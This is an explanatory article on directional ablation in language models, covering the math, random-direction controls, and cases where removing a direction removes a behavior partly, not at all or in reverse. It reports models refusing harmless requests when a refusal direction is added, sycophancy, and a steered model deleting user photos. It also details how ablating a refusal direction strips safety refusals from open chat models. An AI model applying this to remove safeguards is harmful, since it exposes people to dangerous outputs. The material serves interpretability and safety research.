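# When Removing a Single Direction Fails to Remove a Learned Behavior

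## What it means to remove a direction from a language model

Directional ablation edits a language model by deleting one direction from its internal activations. Researchers first find a direction that tracks some behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, then subtract the part of every activation that lies along it. Sometimes the behavior disappears, but sometimes it survives, weakens only partly or grows stronger, and researchers disagree about why. The disagreement matters because deleting a direction takes far less compute than retraining, so it would be an attractive way to remove harmful traits from a model if it worked reliably.

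### Activations, layers and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and runs that vector through a stack of layers. The vectors at the intermediate stages are the model's activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

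Each block computes an output and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than overwriting that vector. The running total at each token position, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers communicate only through it. At each position, the stream holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

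Researchers usually adopt the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption. It holds that a concept, such as "this request is harmful", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the distance an activation reaches along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares processing an input to adjusting sliders, one per direction. The early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

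*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, transformers appear to represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept gives little assurance that another concept has one. The result can also depend on how researchers word the concept. One of the survey's examples is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained to read a property from activations, distinguished black stones from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*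 (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses. A claim like "refusal is one direction" therefore holds, if at all, for a particular model, layer, definition of refusal and set of prompts.

### Computing the direction

The commonest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on inputs that show the behavior and average the activations at some layer and token position; call the result μ₁. Do the same for inputs that do not show it, and call that μ₀. Subtract, then scale the result to length one:

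r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Suppose there are three dimensions instead of several thousand, with μ₁ = (5, 6, 1) and μ₀ = (2, 2, 1). The difference μ₁ − μ₀ is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

This method has a theoretical justification, even though it uses only the averages of the two groups. Nora Belrose, writing for the research group EleutherAI in 2023, considered the case where a researcher's labels are imperfect and the model may rely on a concept that is correlated with the labeled one but not identical to it. Belrose proved that if a linear predictor does better on the labels than a constant guess, its coefficients must point at least partly along the difference in means. Pushing activations in that direction therefore moves every such predictor the intended way, and among all directions of length one, it has the best worst-case effect. An earlier result from the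 same group concerns concept erasure, which means changing activations so that a class of classifiers can no longer detect a property from them. Removing the difference in means is necessary and sufficient to prevent all linear classifiers from detecting a two-valued concept.

Both results concern linear classifiers. The layers of a transformer are not linear, and the proofs do not guarantee that a behavior depends on information a linear classifier can detect.

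### Projecting it out

Given r and an activation h, directional ablation replaces h with

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of h that lies along r, and the formula subtracts it. Take h = (2, 1, 3) and the r from above. Then r·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. The part along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and

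h' = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

As a check, r·h' = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third coordinate is unchanged because r is zero there. The same operation sends both of the averages above, (5, 6, 1) and (2, 2, 1), to (0.32, −0.24, 1). The two groups now have the same mean, so a linear classifier can no longer separate them.

This projection removes the direction from the residual stream at only one place, and later layers can add it back. Suppose the next layer adds (0.5, 1, 0) to h'. The stream becomes (1.3, 0.4, 3), whose component along r is 1.1, more than half of what the projection removed. This can happen even if the later layer isn't reacting to the edit, because it may compute the same information from other parts of the stream or copy it from another token position through attention. Researchers therefore usually apply the projection at every layer and every position. Jalal-Kamali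 (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied it at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

Where a direction is removed can make a large difference. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) removed the same refusal direction in different places, using the same 100 prompts. Removing it at a single layer and token position lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing it at all layers and positions lowered the rate by 45. Layers and positions changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers normally compute r at one layer and remove it at all of them, which assumes that the model represents the concept along the same direction at every layer.

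### Building the removal into the weights

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that the same removal can take the form of a permanent change to the weights, which they call weight orthogonalization. Every block that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix W. If x is the stream before the write and t is the block's internal result, the stream afterwards is x + Wt. Projecting out r gives

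(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t

Here rᵀx is another way of writing the dot product r·x. Now suppose that every earlier write has already had its r component taken out. Then rᵀx = 0, the first bracket is just x, and what remains is x + W't, with

W' = W − r rᵀW

Each column of W is a vector the block can add to the stream, and the edit W' = W − rrᵀW applies the previous section's projection to each column. Since r has unit length, rᵀW' = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0, so the output of W' has no component along r for any input. If the token embeddings and every other matrix that writes to the stream are edited this way, along with any constant terms the blocks add, the stream has no component along r at any layer. Editing the weights therefore has the same effect as the projection, without any intervention while the model runs.

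The two procedures are equivalent, so a behavior that survives one will survive the other. Editing the weights makes the change permanent but does not remove anything more.

### Adding a direction and taking it away

Steering is a simpler operation that adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h' = h + αr, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the behavior. The shift is the same for every input, whereas projection changes each activation in proportion to its component along r and leaves an activation with no such component unchanged. Subtracting r from an activation that never contained it moves that activation to a value the model would not normally produce.

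Arditi and colleagues compared ablating the refusal direction with subtracting it in Llama-3 8B. Both methods left the refusal rate at 1%, but subtraction worsened the model's predictions more. On the model's own answers to harmless prompts, prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.195 for the unedited model, 0.213 after ablation, and 0.441 after subtraction.

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior, while ablating it tests whether the behavior depends on it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses both tests, and treats ablating a single direction as the smallest case of subspace ablation, which can remove several directions at once.

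Adding a direction and removing it need separate tests, because a direction can be nearly enough to cause a behavior that hardly depends on it at that point in the network, and the opposite can also happen. Che and Li studied how models decline to answer questions about people, films or songs they do not know, and computed a known-versus-unknown direction in two models. They then copied the direction's natural value from an unknown-entity question into a known-entity question, and the reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting the "unknown" value in reproduced 89% of the natural gap in declining between the two kinds of question, while taking it out removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Each edit was made at a single layer and token, so the weak removal in Llama may partly reflect how narrow the edit was.

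Ablation is more informative when it stops a behavior than when it doesn't. If the behavior stops and the model otherwise still works, the direction was carrying something the behavior needed. If the behavior continues, the direction may be unnecessary, or the researcher may have estimated it badly or removed it incompletely.

### The random-direction control

A large enough edit will stop a model from refusing by leaving it unable to produce sentences. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random direction to show that an effect is specific to the direction they chose. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to draw each coordinate from a normal distribution and scale the vector to length one. In high dimensions, such a vector is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d,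 where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 2,500, that is around 0.02. In Qwen3-4B, the measured cosines were 0 ± 0.02. Steering with the random vectors at increasing strength produced no clear trend in how often the model abstained from answering, though this result comes from a single run.

A random direction is a weaker control for ablation than it looks. By the same arithmetic, it accounts for on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length, so projecting it out removes almost nothing, while a difference-in-means direction may account for far more. If ablating a random direction doesn't change the behavior, the reason could be the small size of the edit rather than its direction. Jalal-Kamali checked for this by comparing the completions. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but barely changed the rate of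 the behavior. This is reassuring, although the random edit still doesn't fully match the size of the real one.

A single random direction can also mislead by producing a sizable effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering in story generation, one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The intended direction had effects several times larger, but without that comparison a researcher might have mistaken a 7-point shift for a finding. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three stricter kinds of control for steering: random directions of matched size, directions computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and directions matched for how much they disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts. All three had effects near zero, while the real directions had a clear effect. Passing even the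 strictest of these tests shows that a direction is special, but doesn't show that it is the only direction that would work.

### The founding result

Single-direction removal became famous through an experiment on refusal. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, and Arditi and colleagues wanted to know what happens inside a model when it declines. They first looked for a refusal circuit, a set of individual components responsible for the behavior, but found only rough outlines, and working with directions proved much easier.

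"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged activations on harmful and on harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other. This gave one candidate direction for every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then used a separate set of prompts to choose one candidate per model. Ablating the chosen direction had to suppress refusal while changing the model's output little on harmless prompts, and adding it had to induce refusal.

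They then tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful instructions and scored the replies in two ways. One score was based on whether the reply contained stock refusal phrases, and the other came from a classifier that judged whether the reply was safe. Ablation sharply reduced refusals across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores can differ because a reply that doesn't refuse can still be safe. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model explained that the Earth is round.

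Adding the direction at one layer also worked, causing the models to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

The edit did little other damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8, compared with 79.9 before the edit. However, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Some change there is unsurprising, because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues also examined the base versions of four models, which have had no safety training, and found that harmful prompts already activated the same direction. Safety training seems to have linked refusal to an existing representation.

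One of their own results fits poorly with the main finding. On a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B produced harmful replies to 79.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default one. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B barely differed, at 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. It still complied with 75.5% of requests under Llama-2's prompt, which emphasizes safety more, so the wording of the prompt does not explain the contrast. In one of the five model families, the default system prompt therefore restored most of the protection with the direction still removed.

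The authors cautioned that the finding might not carry over to untested models, especially larger or proprietary ones. They said their method of extracting the direction relied on heuristics and was probably not the best available, and they offered the work as an existence proof more than a careful study of extraction. They considered each of their measures of coherence flawed in some way. They also declined to say what the direction means, since it might stand for "harm", "danger", or nothing a person would recognize. They did not report ablating a random direction, but benchmark scores barely changed, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the loss of refusal. Later work, which *Centered Ablation* (2026) reviews, has challenged the idea that refusal occupies only one direction.

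### Why it raised hopes for other behaviors

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post that previewed the paper, hypothesized that harmful requests of all kinds activate one intermediate feature, roughly "should refuse", which drives all of the model's refusal behavior. If this feature is a bottleneck, erasing it should block every form of refusal, and injecting it should cause the model to refuse. Both predictions came true.

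If refusal passes through a bottleneck, other trained behaviors might too, and the method that removed this safeguard could also remove harmful behaviors. Refusal is a product of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and so are many of the behaviors that worry safety researchers. The post suggested checking backdoor triggers next, which are hidden cues that switch a model into some unwanted mode. It cited an early report from the AI company Anthropic that "sleeper agent" behavior might also depend on a single dimension. Ablation was also appealing because it takes only two sets of prompts and some averaging, while fine-tuning a behavior away takes examples of how the model should respond instead. Ablation also appeared to leave the rest of the model unaffected.

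The method can also change behaviors other than refusal. Jalal-Kamali applied it to Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to respond to mildly uncomfortable requests with clarifying questions instead of an answer. Without steering, the model did this on 40% of 50 test prompts. Adding the difference-in-means direction at the highest strength raised the rate to 86%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the rate to zero. Ablating the direction at every layer cut the number of such replies from 21 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23. The direction clearly mattered, but 43% of the behavior in the first half and 22% in the second remained after it was removed.

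## Documented cases of partial, absent and reversed effects

Llama 3.3 70B still asked some clarifying questions after directional ablation. In other experiments, deleting a direction changed nothing or made the behavior more common. One measure covers all of these outcomes. If the behavior occurs at rate p₀ before the edit and p₁ after it, the share removed is

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

The share is 1 for complete removal, between 0 and 1 for partial removal, and about 0 if the edit has no effect. A negative share is a reversal, in which the behavior became more common. The share is undefined when p₀ is zero, because there was no behavior to remove.

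Removing a large share of a behavior can be misleading if the edit also damages the model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately damaged to produce impaired language. Deleting a direction associated with each impairment removed the impaired answers but also changed the undamaged model's answer in all 54 cases. The edit disrupted language in general, so its success doesn't show that the impairment depended on that direction.

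*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give up a correct answer, a form of sycophancy, and uses several controls to isolate the effect of ablating a direction. The researchers run the edited and unedited models through the same code, so that only the projection differs. Because ablation can also change a model's initial answer, they compare only the questions that both versions got right at first. They also ablate a direction that failed their validation tests. If that changed the behavior too, the edit would probably be disturbing the model more generally.

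### Partial removal: clarifying questions

Jalal-Kamali tried to remove a behavior found in Llama during a comparison of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models labeled one another's replies to a set of 100 everyday requests, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away," and each reply received the label that the judges chose most often. Llama's replies to 42 of the requests were labeled "derail." The label covers any reply that neither complies nor declines, including one that goes off task, but most of Llama's asked clarifying questions.

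Jalal-Kamali split the prompts in half, computed the direction from one half using activations at layer 40, and ablated it at every layer on the other half. A second test swapped the halves. Ablation reduced derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other, reductions of 57% and 78%.

The edited and unedited models received the same prompts, so the prompts that changed category can be counted. In the test that began with 21 derailed replies, 14 prompts stopped producing them and 2 started. In the other test, 18 stopped and none started. If the edit had no effect, each prompt that changed would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of all 18 going the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)¹⁸, or about 0.000008, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2 would be about 0.004.

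When Jalal-Kamali ablated a random direction instead, four prompts changed category in the first test and none in the second. A few labels can evidently change under any edit, so the two newly derailed replies are probably noise.

The reduction is therefore real, but its size is uncertain. With 50 prompts per test, the 95% confidence intervals for the remaining rate are about 10 to 31% and about 4 to 21%. They overlap, so the difference between the two tests could be due to chance.

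Some of the remainder could come from error in estimating the direction. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, well above chance but well below 1. If both are equally noisy, independent estimates of one true direction, each would have a cosine of about √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with it, and projecting out either estimate would leave about 18% of the signal along the true direction. Jalal-Kamali also tried a regularized regression in place of the difference in means. It separated the two kinds of prompt about as well, but its directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29. Quite different directions can therefore predict the behavior about equally well, so predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which one to delete.

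Subtracting the direction at the highest strength eliminated the behavior, but this does not show that the direction carries all of it. The subtracted vector was about as long as a typical activation at layer 40, so it can push an activation's component along the direction well past zero, while ablation only sets that component to zero.

### Partial removal: the language of the reply

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested whether one direction determines which language a model writes in, using Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). At each layer, Srivastav ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the model's activations for sentences in two languages. The "language axis" was whichever of the top 150 components best separated the languages.

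Steering Qwen's layer 18 activations toward English along this axis reduced the share of Chinese characters in its replies to Chinese prompts from 89.0% to 0.1%. A random push of the same size reduced it only to 86.6%.

Ablation was less effective. Srivastav removed the axis at one layer at a time by setting each activation's position along it to the average over both languages. Doing this in Qwen's early and middle layers left the Chinese share at 89.0%, while doing it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%, with the model mostly switching to English. Ablating the axis at Llama's last layer similarly reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. These were relative reductions of 80% in Qwen and 72% in Llama.

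The failures in earlier layers are weak evidence, because later layers can restore the language signal. The Chinese that remained after removal at the last layer is stronger evidence, because no later layer can do this. Something other than this axis still favored Chinese characters. The averages don't show whether most replies contained some Chinese or a minority were entirely in Chinese. Steering the last layers also often produced repetitive loops, so some of the drop in Chinese may reflect damage to the output.

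Srivastav describes Spanish as the clearest case of incomplete removal but gives no figures for it. Because Spanish and English share an alphabet, Srivastav measured Spanish output by the probability that a language-identification program assigned to Spanish, rather than by counting characters. Steering could still bring that probability to zero.

Srivastav concludes that language is "messier" than refusal and that models encode it partly redundantly, across several dimensions. That may be right, but the method would leave some information about language behind even without redundancy. The experiment removed only one principal component, and the difference between the mean Chinese and English activations can be spread over many. Linear classifiers could probably still have told the languages apart afterwards. Removing the full difference in means would have prevented this.

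*LangFIR* (2026) removed two language-specific features per layer from Llama 3.1 8B, which selectively worsened the model's predictions on text in the language concerned. The researchers tested Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese with 100 sentences each, and the effect in late layers was weaker for Chinese. The results show that the model uses these features, but not that removing them stops it from writing in the language.

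### No effect: the pain axis

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction representing pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They counted grief, humiliation and repeated failure as pain, along with physical injury, and did not claim to show that the models feel anything. To find the direction, they took the difference in means between sentences describing pain and sentences about related things, such as fear, anger or harmless bodily sensations, then removed from that difference the main directions along which the comparison sentences varied.

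The result passed the usual tests. In every model, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher along the direction than a randomly chosen comparison sentence at least 93% of the time. Adding the direction produced expressions of distress in all 25 models. When given neutral prompts, such as one about putting an object in a drawer, the models wrote about being trapped, worthless or a failure.

The researchers then removed the direction using weight orthogonalization. They tested each model on 100 conversations in which a user manipulated, insulted or repeatedly rejected it, or accused it of moral failure. The nine conditions included the unedited model, two versions of the pain direction (one from rigidly templated sentences and one from natural ones), both versions together, fear, negative emotion and a random direction. By taking measurements during generation, the researchers confirmed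 that removing a single direction brought the projection along it to zero at every layer.

In 24 of the 25 models, the replies stayed essentially the same. Removing a subspace built from pain directions at several layers made no difference, nor did projecting the direction out while the model ran. The edits made while the model ran were less reliable, however. One version, which used a different direction at each layer, reduced the measured projection by only about 40%. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore relied more on the other two methods.

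The researchers also advise caution about the whole result because the models expressed no distress before any edit, so ablation had none to remove (p₀ was zero in the formula above). The unedited models mostly agreed with the hostile user or replied that AI has no human feelings. The researchers conclude only that removing the direction does not change this baseline. If pain-related activity affects a model in ways that already don't show in its text, this test would miss the effect of removing it.

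The exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest instruction-tuned model in the study. It normally took hostile messages seriously, but removing the pain direction sometimes made it treat them as jokes. When told "You think nothing. You feel nothing," the edited model complimented the user's sense of humor. The model treated hostility as a joke in none of the 100 conversations before the edit, and in none after removing fear, negative emotion or a random direction. It did so in 6 after removing the templated version of the pain direction, 17 after removing the natural version, and 26 after removing both. Counting distressed replies would not have shown this change.

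In a separate experiment, ablation would also have had no behavior to remove. A fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B chose between a button that permanently deleted the user's photos and one that did nothing. It pressed the harmful button in 75% of trials when the researchers added the pain direction and in none without it. The researchers then tested it in 140 conversations with hostile users, which activate the direction naturally, without adding the direction themselves. The model never pressed the harmful button in 560 choices.

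### Reversal: the duplication direction

Removing a direction can also make a fault worse. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found an example in Pythia 160M, a small model with publicly released copies from throughout its training. The task is to complete a sentence that names one person twice and another once. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the model scored the correct name higher than the other name only 31.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. By the end of training, the model was almost always right.

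The model may have made the error because it detected the repeated name and wrongly favored it. Dahiya and Blondin trained a linear decoder on activations at the second "John" to detect whether the name had appeared before. They subtracted the decoder's direction from those activations in increasing amounts. Accuracy should have improved if the direction was causing the error, but it fell with each increase.

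| Multiple of the direction subtracted | Correct name preferred | Average score of correct name minus repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 29.7% | −0.807 |
| 1 | 29.0% | −0.859 |
| 2 | 27.0% | −0.954 |
| 4 | 23.0% | −1.072 |

Accuracy stayed roughly the same when the researchers removed control directions instead, including one from a decoder trained on shuffled labels, a random one perpendicular to the duplication direction, and five other random ones. They fitted the duplication direction on the same 300 prompts they used for the test. This would normally make a direction look more effective than it is, so it doesn't explain why removing this one had the opposite of the expected effect.

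The effect is modest. At the largest dose, the rate of wrong choices rose from 68.3% to 77.0%, so the share removed was about −13%. At a dose of 1, the model got only eight more prompts wrong. The edit covered a single token position and used fixed multiples of the direction, so it resembles negative steering at least as much as full ablation. The behavior is a preference between two names, but the model's most likely next word was neither name on nearly 99% of prompts.

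Other experiments showed that the activations at the second "John" did contribute to the error. Replacing them with random vectors of the same length, across three layers, raised the average score difference from −0.753 to +0.167, so the model now slightly favored the correct name. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to 21 attention heads, the separate units inside attention blocks, which copied the repeated name toward the output. The direction that best revealed the repetition did not cause the error and may even have reduced it slightly.

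An edit that repairs a behavior at one stage of training can break it at another. In the fully trained model, information at the second mention had become essential to the correct answer, and replacing the same activations with random vectors lowered the score difference by 4.126.

### Telling a floor effect from a failure

A floor effect occurs when a measurement starts so near its lowest possible value that it has no room to fall. The distress result in *The Pain Axis* is an example. In a real failure, the behavior is also no rarer after ablation than before, but it was common enough beforehand that a successful removal would have measurably reduced it.

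The statistical test used for the clarifying questions gives a rough estimate of how common a behavior must be for its removal to be detectable. Suppose ablation works perfectly, removing the behavior wherever it appeared and introducing it nowhere else. With five prompts that initially show the behavior, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. With six, it is about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a 50-prompt test, the behavior must therefore appear on at least six prompts, or 12%, for even a perfect removal to be significant. If a harmful trait such as emergent misalignment appeared in 2% of replies, researchers would need about 300 prompts to expect six cases. Reversals are hard to detect when the behavior is already common, because a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests can increase its refusals by at most 5 percentage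 points.

A better test of the pain direction would need prompts that reliably draw out distress without steering. Adding the direction and then ablating it at every later layer would not help, because the ablation would remove what the researchers had added.

Llama's clarifying questions are the strongest evidence of incomplete removal among these cases. The questions were common before the edit, the edit covered every layer, and random directions had little effect, but a substantial part of the behavior remained. The direction also predicted the behavior and could produce it when added, so a direction can pass both tests even if deleting it doesn't eliminate the behavior. The language experiments also started from a high baseline, but they edited one layer at a time and removed only one component of the difference between languages. The behavior that remained could equally be due to an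 incomplete edit or to a second mechanism that produces the same behavior.

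## The view that one direction is enough if it is found and removed correctly

When a behavior survives ablation, the simplest explanation is that the edit was incomplete, because this requires no second mechanism. Researchers may have edited too few places, moved the activations to the wrong value, or deleted a direction that only partly matches the intended one. The best evidence for this view comes from studies of refusal. Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusal in 13 models using one carefully chosen direction per model, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* also finds that one direction can control safety-trained refusal. In several other experiments, a weak or destructive edit worked once researchers corrected the method.

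### Editing too few places

When Che and Li widened their edit from one layer and token position to every layer and position, the drop in refusal grew from 5 percentage points (95% CI 1 to 10) to 45 (95% CI 35 to 55). The refusals came from Gemma 2 2B under an explicit instruction to refuse, so the result concerns obedience to an instruction rather than safety training. Che and Li also tried setting the component along the direction at the single site to its average on prompts with an instruction to answer, instead of to zero. Refusal fell by 6 points, about the same as with zero. Anyone who had run only these single-site edits could have concluded that the direction was unimportant.

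In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) varied only the layers and edited every position each time. They studied models that attach a speech encoder to a text model, and played them harmful requests in a synthetic voice. They measured the refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for opening words such as "Sorry" with its scores for words such as "Sure". A higher margin means a stronger tendency to refuse.

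In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin was 6.85 before any edit. Ablating the direction at one early layer lowered it by 0.10, while ablating at one middle layer lowered it by 7.10. A linear readout separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at both layers, so a researcher who chose the layer by readout accuracy could have picked the early one, where ablation had little effect. Ablating at eight consecutive layers, starting with the early one, lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may restore what a single early edit removes, but the evidence is weak because ablating at the last of the eight layers alone has a large effect.

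Lowering the margin did not always change the written reply. The table shows the effect of ablating at one layer in four models. The "implied margin" column gives the sum of the first two figures.

| Model | Margin before | Change | Implied margin after | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
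| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

The edit reduced the refusal margin by a similar amount in every model, but Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with larger margins, so on average they probably still leaned toward refusal afterwards. Their remaining margins are only estimates, because the initial margins and the changes come from separate runs. If the estimates are roughly right, the edit was too small for these two models, which could explain their remaining refusals without a second mechanism.

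### Moving activations to the wrong value

Directional ablation sets the component along r to zero, which makes sense only if zero means that the behavior is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that there is no reason to expect this. Typical activations lie far from the origin, and an ordinary input can have a large component along r without showing the behavior. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant marks where "absent" lies. The corrected edit removes the component along r and then puts back the amount that inputs without the behavior have on average:

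h' = h − r(r·h) + r(r·μ₀)

In the earlier worked example, the averages are μ₁ = (5, 6, 1) and μ₀ = (2, 2, 1), and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Plain projection moves both averages to (0.32, −0.24, 1), which is not near either of them. Since r·μ₀ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, the correction adds back 2.8r = (1.68, 2.24, 0), which brings both to (2, 2, 1), or μ₀. The corrected projection always moves both averages to μ₀ because μ₁ and μ₀ differ only along r.

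Plain projection can go wrong in different ways, depending on where zero falls relative to the neutral and behavior averages. In the example, it pushes activations past the neutral value, which could cause damage. If the neutral average were −3 along r and the behavior's average 3, projection would move activations only halfway to neutral and might remove only part of the behavior. If the averages were −8 and −2, it would move activations away from neutral and could strengthen the behavior. Weight orthogonalization has the same problem because it also fixes the component at zero.

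The best evidence for the affine edit comes from one of the ten models Marshall and colleagues tested, a chat model built on RWKV, which is a recurrent architecture rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made the model produce strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit left its text coherent.

The correction was less successful at giving full control over refusal. If it worked perfectly, a given setting would produce the same refusal rate on harmful and harmless prompts. It came closer to this than simple addition did, but a gap remained, and no method worked on some models. Marshall and colleagues also tried LEACE, a more sophisticated linear concept erasure method, which did not help and often made things worse. They suggest that the directions may be flawed or that linear methods may not fully erase refusal. Only the first explanation fits the view that better technique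 would be enough.

### Overlap with what all activations share

A language model's activations have a lot in common whatever the text is about. *Centered Ablation* examines the last layer, where they cluster around one shared direction, and attributes several failures to overlap between that direction and the one researchers delete.

To see why overlap matters, suppose, as a simplification, that every activation has a shared part of size 10, plus a part specific to the behavior, which is 15 on target inputs and 0 on ordinary ones. An ideal direction would follow only the specific part, but suppose the estimated direction has components of −0.6 along the shared part and 0.8 along the specific part. Ordinary inputs then have a component of −6 along the estimated direction, and target inputs have −6 + 12 = 6. Projecting out this direction sets both to zero. It therefore disturbs ordinary text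 as much as the target text, and moves the target only half the distance between the two groups along that direction.

Llama-3.2-3B comes close to this pattern. The average cosine between its activations and the refusal direction was −0.28 on harmless prompts and 0.32 on harmful ones. After standard ablation at the last layer, the model still opened 86% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. Correcting for the overlap lowered this to 19%. The corrected edit also substantially reworded fewer harmless answers, 26% instead of 44%. In Gemma-2-9B, standard ablation made the text collapse into repetition on half of the prompts, and the correction cut this to 1%.

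The affine correction addresses the same problem only on average. The size of the shared part varies across inputs, so editing along an overlapping direction still disturbs the model's responses to individual harmless prompts. In the three models with the most overlap, the share of harmless answers that were reworded was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with the affine correction than with the overlap correction. On harmful prompts, the affine correction was at least as effective in most models.

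Collapsed text also distorts the measurements. *Centered Ablation* ran two standard classifiers of harmful output on 120 collapsed replies from Gemma-2-9B. The HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% of them harmful, and Llama Guard labeled 98.3% harmful, although the two largely agreed on fluent replies. The same broken model can therefore appear to have kept or lost its safeguard, depending on the classifier. By Llama Guard's labels, the standard edit seemed to produce harmful answers to 64.8% of requests, compared with 18.4% for the corrected edit. Counting collapsed replies as failures lowered these figures to 15.8% and 17.3%.

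Multiple-choice tests did not reveal the side effects either. No edit changed MMLU scores by more than 0.7 points, even though one caused a model to substantially reword 88% of its answers to harmless prompts. Most of the reworded answers were about as good as the originals, so the edit changed the model's behavior more than it reduced its ability. But stable benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they seem that an edit has no side effects.

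### Deleting the wrong thing

A difference in means captures whatever differs between two sets of inputs, which may not be what the researcher intended. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this in Llama-3-8B. The user stated opposite opinions in two separate conversations and asked whether the model agreed. On seven of 25 topics, including whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with both opinions.

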